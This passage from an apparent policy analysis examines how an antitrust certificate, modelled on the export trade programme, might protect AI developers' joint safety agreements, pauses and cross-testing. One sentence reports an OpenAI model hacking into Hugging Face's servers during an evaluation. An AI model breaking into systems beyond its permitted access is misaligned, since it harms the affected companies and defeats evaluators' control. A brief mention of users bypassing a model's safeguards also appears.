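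The strict purpose test may defeat the aim of the bill. Nearly every developer has some commercial interest in a pause, because the leader keeps its lead and a company that is behind gets time to catch up. If a plaintiff finds an email in which a manager welcomes such a benefit, a jury might decide that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial. The company would then lose the exemption and could owe treble damages. In-house lawyers who will not approve a conversation today might not approve a pause on those terms.

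When the defence succeeds, an injured rival or customer cannot recover even its proven loss. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction by showing that the agreement would probably increase the covered security risks overall, but could not stop a sincere safety agreement for seriously damaging competition. An earlier draft, which the Law Reform Institute wrote in 2025, would have let the Justice Department and the FTC stop any anticompetitive conduct that only the exemption made lawful.

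The Justice Department would also have to keep the notices secret and could use them only for injunctions. A small developer might lose access to a model it depends on and never learn that the owners of several models had agreed to withhold them. The sponsors also included no time limit on a pause and no expiry date for the exemption, although the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended expiry dates for all antitrust immunities.

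Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That is plausible for shared warnings, where the companies have little to gain from cheating, but less convincing for joint limits. The people most likely to object to joint limits would not see the notice, and the Justice Department would have no duty or deadline to examine it.

### Other proposals

Felstead prefers to build on existing laws. The joint research law now excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". A court could still strike down an unreasonable pause, and injured parties could still recover their actual loss. Felstead also sees merit in an exemption for information sharing alone, as in the Law Reform Institute's draft.

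| Measure | Conduct covered | Government approval | Main limits on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Whatever the agencies choose to address | None | Agencies can change their minds; private and state suits remain |
| Amended joint research law | Joint research, plus safety pauses with specific triggers | None; notification limits damages | Rule of reason, time limits and review of pauses |
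| Law Reform Institute draft, 2025 | Sharing information or assistance about frontier model risks | None | Injunctions against anticompetitive conduct |
| S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 | Sharing information or assistance, and joint limits, for six listed risks | None; notice before joint limits | Burden of proof, exclusive purpose, internal controls and narrower injunctions |

None of these proposals includes an export-style certificate, and neither do the reforms in Felstead's 2026 article or the Chamber's published answers. The closest existing procedure is the business review letter.

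## An AI safety agreement put through the certificate process

Suppose four leading AI developers want to make three promises to each other. They would share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would test each other's models before release. Each would also hold back any of its models that crossed a set threshold on those tests until somebody had checked that the safeguards work.

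The 1982 Act could cover only a small part of the agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce includes data-based services in its definition of export trade, so the developers could probably apply for a certificate covering foreign access to their models. They could not get one for releases in the United States. This section therefore assumes that Congress copies the Act's certificate system into a new law for domestic safety agreements. No current proposal takes this form, so the account below of how such a law would work is inference from the export programme, except where a named source makes the argument.

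### Writing the application

An export certificate protects only the conduct it describes, and AI developers would benefit from having to be equally exact. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A promise to "hold back dangerous models" specifies none of these. A better version would name the test, the score that triggers a hold, and the outside laboratory that decides when the safeguards are good enough, and it would limit the hold to, say, 60 days.

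Writing down the terms of a pause is risky without a certificate. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement. Under a certificate, the same terms would show what conduct the law protects, which may be the best reason to copy the export model.

However, the developers would have to negotiate those terms before they could apply. An export certificate can cover planning, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, but a first certificate does not protect earlier conversations. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have avoided even discussing how to counter distillation, and their lawyers would be unlikely to let them discuss release thresholds without antitrust protection.

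Congress could solve this by letting developers first get a certificate for negotiations held with a fixed agenda and a lawyer present, and then apply for another covering the agreement. This would require a second review, and rivals would spend weeks discussing their release plans to negotiate an agreement that the government might refuse to certify.

Anthropic wants any pause to include developers in several countries, according to Felstead. Foreign developers could join as members, but all members would still face other countries' competition laws.

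The three promises would probably fare differently under the existing standards:

| Promise | What rivals might learn | Useful conditions | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test results | Weak points in each other's models | Safety staff only; no prices, customers or launch dates | Approval |
| Test unreleased models | What a rival will soon sell | Outside laboratory, secure access and written records | Approval with strict conditions |
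| Hold back models over the threshold | That a rival's launch will be late | Objective test, outside checker and time limit | Refusal, unless holds would be rare |

### Conditions on meetings and testing

The Chlor/Alkali certificate required a lawyer at every discussion of prices, sales or contracts. That rule would suit a quarterly meeting about thresholds, but not researchers who exchange messages all day. Controlling who takes part would be more practical. An AI safety certificate could bar people who test a rival's model from working on their own company's competing products for six months.

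Even then, a tester who finds that a rival's model can do a week of programming unaided has learned the model's main selling point, whether or not anyone discloses the launch date.

Rivals also make poor judges, because they gain customers when a competitor's model fails and its launch is delayed. An outside laboratory would reduce both problems, but it might miss things that a rival would catch, because the developers' own staff may know the most about testing such models.

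A certificate would also need security conditions, which certificates for exporters of apples and caustic soda never needed. Running an unreleased model in more places gives it more chances to do damage and thieves more chances to steal it. Just Security mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

The rules on private suits would transfer easily. In the earlier hypothetical, 10 million subscribers each lose $2 a month during a six-month slowdown. Single damages would reduce the developers' exposure from $360 million to $120 million. Fee-shifting might protect them even more, because a subscriber who has lost $12 is unlikely to risk paying the legal costs of four large companies, even if the claim is sound.

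### Why a joint hold would probably fail

Congress would have to rewrite the standards that protect other exporters so that they protect other AI developers instead. It would drop the ban on bringing exports back for sale in the United States, which would make no sense for products already sold there. The standards on domestic competition and prices, which are the hardest to meet, could stay as they are.

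Suppose the four developers have 30, 25, 20 and 10 percent of the US market. Treating them as if they had merged raises the HHI by

(30 + 25 + 20 + 10)² − (30² + 25² + 20² + 10²) = 7,225 − 2,025 = 5,200 points.

That is 37 times the rise for Chlor/Alkali's caustic soda, and far above the 100-point limit in the current merger guidelines.

A smaller group would not solve the problem. If only the two smallest developers took part, the rise would still be 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. Their combined market share of 30 percent would also be too large for the safe harbours that ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has recommended to the antitrust agencies. Those would cover groups with up to 20 percent of a market, or 25 percent for joint research.

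The index is only a first screen, and it overstates the effect of this agreement because the developers would still compete on price and for customers. Reviewers could therefore approve the sharing and testing with suitable conditions. The hold is harder to approve because the developers are asking for permission to restrict what they sell at home. Conditions on an export certificate, such as having a lawyer at meetings, are meant to prevent spillover into the domestic market, so they would not remove a restriction that applies there directly.

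How much the hold restricts competition depends on how many models cross the threshold. If only the smallest developer's next model crosses it, customers can still buy new models from the other three. If all four developers' next models cross it, customers in 85 percent of the market have to wait for an upgrade, and the developers have less reason to cut the price of their old models. All four could well cross at about the same time if their models are similarly capable. Reviewers would have to approve or refuse the promise without knowing how many models would cross.

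The export standards don't count benefits unrelated to competition, such as a safer world, so Congress would have to add a public-benefit test. The test might let officials approve a hold if it addresses a listed danger, no milder measure would work, and the reduction in risk is worth the loss to customers. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to this kind of weighing, arguing that it is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" and that accepting one goal unrelated to competition could lead to accepting many others.

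A statute could deal with part of that objection. It could change the agencies' remit and, as the Schiff and Banks bill does, limit the test to a short list of dangers, but it could not give officials the expertise.

Officials would have to guess how much a hold reduces the chance of disaster. In the subscriber example, a two-month hold costs customers $40 million. If the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 trillion, the hold is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 25,000. Officials should therefore approve if they believe the reduction is 1 in 1,000 and refuse if they believe it is 1 in a million. These figures are invented, but officials could not use any existing test of AI models to determine which estimate is right.

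### Reviewers who understand the models

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines what the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would need in order to work. Khan finds no agreed way to evaluate whether people might lose control of an AI system, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed methods.

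AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* is more sceptical. It argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures, it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe.

Reviewers of a safety agreement would not have to decide whether any model is safe, only whether the agreement fits the danger it is supposed to reduce. But they would still need to know what the agreement's threshold measures. A threshold based on how well a model can help make a weapon would apply to only some models. One based on general ability would apply to nearly every improved model, so the developers would in effect have agreed not to improve their products. A reviewer who knows antitrust law but not AI might see little difference between the two.

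The export programme's small staff could not do this work. Congress could require a written technical finding from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, but this would cost money and take time.

The applicants could also influence the result, because under OpenAI's framework CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it measures. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party before it. Here, the four developers would be that party.

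Congress should also change the rule that treats the Justice Department's silence as concurrence. Chlor/Alkali got its certificate that way, but silence would be a poor way to approve an agreement among companies with 85 percent of a market. Khan identifies a similar weakness in OpenAI's framework, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Reviews with such deadlines work only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

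Requiring the Justice Department to concur in writing, with reasons, would fix this and give a court something to review if an outsider challenged the certificate. But the department could then block an agreement by never answering. Applicants could have a right to sue for an answer, but a lawsuit might easily take longer than the hold they wanted to agree on.

### The department that would receive the secrets

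Developers might not want to tell the Commerce Department what their unreleased models can do. In 2026, Commerce used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model, after reports that users could bypass the model's safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that the company disabled access to the most powerful version.

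OpenAI later limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress considers it certain that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

A certificate would bring the developers some legal protection, but the information they disclose in applying could give Commerce a reason to restrict their next product. Exporters also worried about disclosure, but Commerce mainly wanted to help them sell more.

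The new law could forbid Commerce from using the application for anything except the antitrust review. Officials might then learn that a model can help someone build a weapon and be barred from acting on it. Congress would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies, and that exception would bring back much of the developers' fear.

### Ninety days

The certificate would cover a standing agreement, so the developers would not have to wait through another ninety-day review for each model. Once they had the certificate, a hold could start on the day a model crossed the threshold.

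Delay would matter more when the developers first applied and whenever they changed the agreement. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be about two-thirds longer after ninety days and about two and a half times as long after 165 days, the time Northwest Fruit Exporters waited for permission to let one grower export cherries. A test that was demanding when the developers applied could be too easy by the time they had an answer.

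Expedited review would be too slow for an emergency, because the 30-day minimum after the first notice would still apply. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. If the developers had applied for a certificate to deal with the same problem together, the controls would have ended before the public comment period did.

Congress could allow provisional approval. Protection might begin five working days after filing unless the Justice Department objected, and last until the final decision. However, a bad agreement could do harm before anyone had examined it properly. In the subscriber example, an unjustified hold costs customers $20 million a month, so they would lose $60 million during a 90-day review. Limiting provisional holds to 30 days would reduce that loss to $20 million.

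A time limit works less well for shared information, because a company that has learned a rival's plans cannot forget them when the approval ends. Developers could also use provisional approval to avoid a decision by withdrawing their application just before a refusal and filing again. Allowing each agreement only one provisional period would prevent that, if officials could recognise a reworded agreement as the same one.

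The developers might instead ask Commerce to certify a procedure for updating the tests. The outside laboratory could then replace an outdated test without an amendment. This would save months, but the government would be approving thresholds before they were written.

### Public notice

The U.S. Department of Commerce says officials and applicants have been able to write the export programme's public notices without revealing confidential information. Confidential information is fairly easy to protect when the notice describes a plan to set a joint price for almonds.

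A certificate application for an AI safety agreement might include test questions about making a virus more dangerous, the answers a model gave, and known ways around its safeguards. Publishing that material would help the people the tests are meant to stop. Even a careful summary could reveal which danger the developers think is close.

The obvious change is to put such details in a confidential annex. The public notice would still name the members, describe the kind of restriction, give its maximum duration and explain how another developer could join.

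But a small developer cannot show that a threshold is unfair without seeing it. Under the *Horizons* ruling, it could not remedy this by bringing new evidence to court later.

Congress could let an independent expert with a security clearance read the annex and comment on behalf of customers and small developers. That would help, but the expert could not tell them what the annex contained, so they could not point out what the expert missed. Outsiders would still know more than under the U.S. Senate bill, which would keep the developers' whole notice secret.

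### What low use would mean

Only 69 organisations held export certificates in 2024, but that is weak evidence that a similar law for AI would fail, because Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in total. If four of them shared a certificate, the programme would have one holder and would cover most of the industry.

More useful measures would be the number of new models an outsider tested before release, or how quickly one developer's warning reached the others. Even these figures would partly reflect cooperation that would have happened anyway.

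Developers, like exporters, would not apply if they already considered their conduct safe from antitrust liability or expected the government to refuse, so a lack of applications could also have several causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apparently felt no need for special protection before they began their safety talks in 2026. A certificate would probably be most useful for testing each other's unreleased models and agreeing to short holds.

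Many exporters could rely on the FTAIA instead of a certificate, but developers who restrict their US sales could not. Developers might therefore need certificates more than exporters did, so the low number of export certificates is weak evidence that developers would not apply.

Export certificates helped some firms that already wanted to work together, but there is little sign that they gave other firms a reason to start. A certificate alone may not persuade AI developers to cooperate, because they have strong reasons not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed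 a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

To see what legal protection can change, suppose a joint hold is worth $100 million to a developer because it reduces the risk of an accident, while continuing to race is worth $50 million.

- If the agreement brings $60 million in expected antitrust costs, it is worth only $40 million, and the developer races on.
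- If a certificate cuts those costs to $10 million, the agreement is worth $90 million, and the developer signs.
- If racing on is worth $120 million, the developer refuses even when the antitrust costs are zero.

A developer that signs the agreement may still be tempted to cheat. If it could make $150 million by releasing its model while the others held theirs back, it would keep its commitment only if it expected inspections and penalties. A certificate could help by making it lawful for the developers to agree on both.

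Congress could also offer stronger protection, such as removing private damages altogether. In this example, that would save the developer another $10 million, which would change its decision only if continuing to race were worth between $90 million and $100 million. Customers and small developers could no longer recover their losses from an agreement that the government had approved by mistake, and only the government would have a reason to uncover such mistakes.

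### Could the certificate shelter a cartel?

Critics could object that the certificate would give the largest AI companies government approval to stop competing. The developers would meet regularly, learn about each other's products and agree on when to release them, while the Justice Department gave up most of its power to sue. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI markets are already concentrated and that an unregulated AI oligopoly would do economic, social and political harm.

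Developers could abuse a safety agreement by setting the threshold just above the level of their current models, then continuing to sell those models and putting off the expense of the next generation. Felstead describes how developers might also agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research, or how one might concentrate on business customers while another took consumers. AEI adds that startups can absorb the cost of government approval less easily than established companies, so the procedure itself might protect the established companies.

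Supporters of a certificate could reply that it would expose the agreement to more scrutiny than the alternatives. The largest developers are already talking in private. The Schiff and Banks bill would let them start a joint hold after sending a secret notice that no official has to approve. A certificate would require public notice, review before protection begins and annual reports, and it would carry conditions that the government could enforce. A secret agreement on prices would still be a crime.

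Narechania and Sitaraman give this reply some indirect support. They argue that rules set in advance are likely to control AI companies better than antitrust enforcement after the fact, though they do not propose certificates. Felstead also favours a narrow legal route for safety agreements, as long as its conditions keep it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion".

The reply is convincing for shared test results and joint testing, where conditions on the certificate can remove most of the danger. It is weaker for joint holds. Under the export rules, a hold that turned out to be a cartel would keep its protection for months while the government revoked the certificate, and customers could recover only single damages.

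Competition from developers outside the agreement would not prevent short delays either. Just Security quotes an estimate that foreign developers are four to six months behind American ones. If that is right, the four developers could hold back their models for 60 days and still have the best products on sale. They would risk losing customers only if they held models back for much longer, or repeatedly.

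The certificate's terms could make a cartel less rewarding. An outside body could set the threshold, and only the model that crossed it would be held back, so its developer would lose sales to the others. This prospect would also make developers less willing to sign. Each hold could end automatically after 60 days, but a developer might then release a model whose safeguards did not work. The certificate could give any developer that accepted the testing rules a right to join, which would stop the four from shutting out smaller rivals but give more companies access to details of dangerous capabilities.
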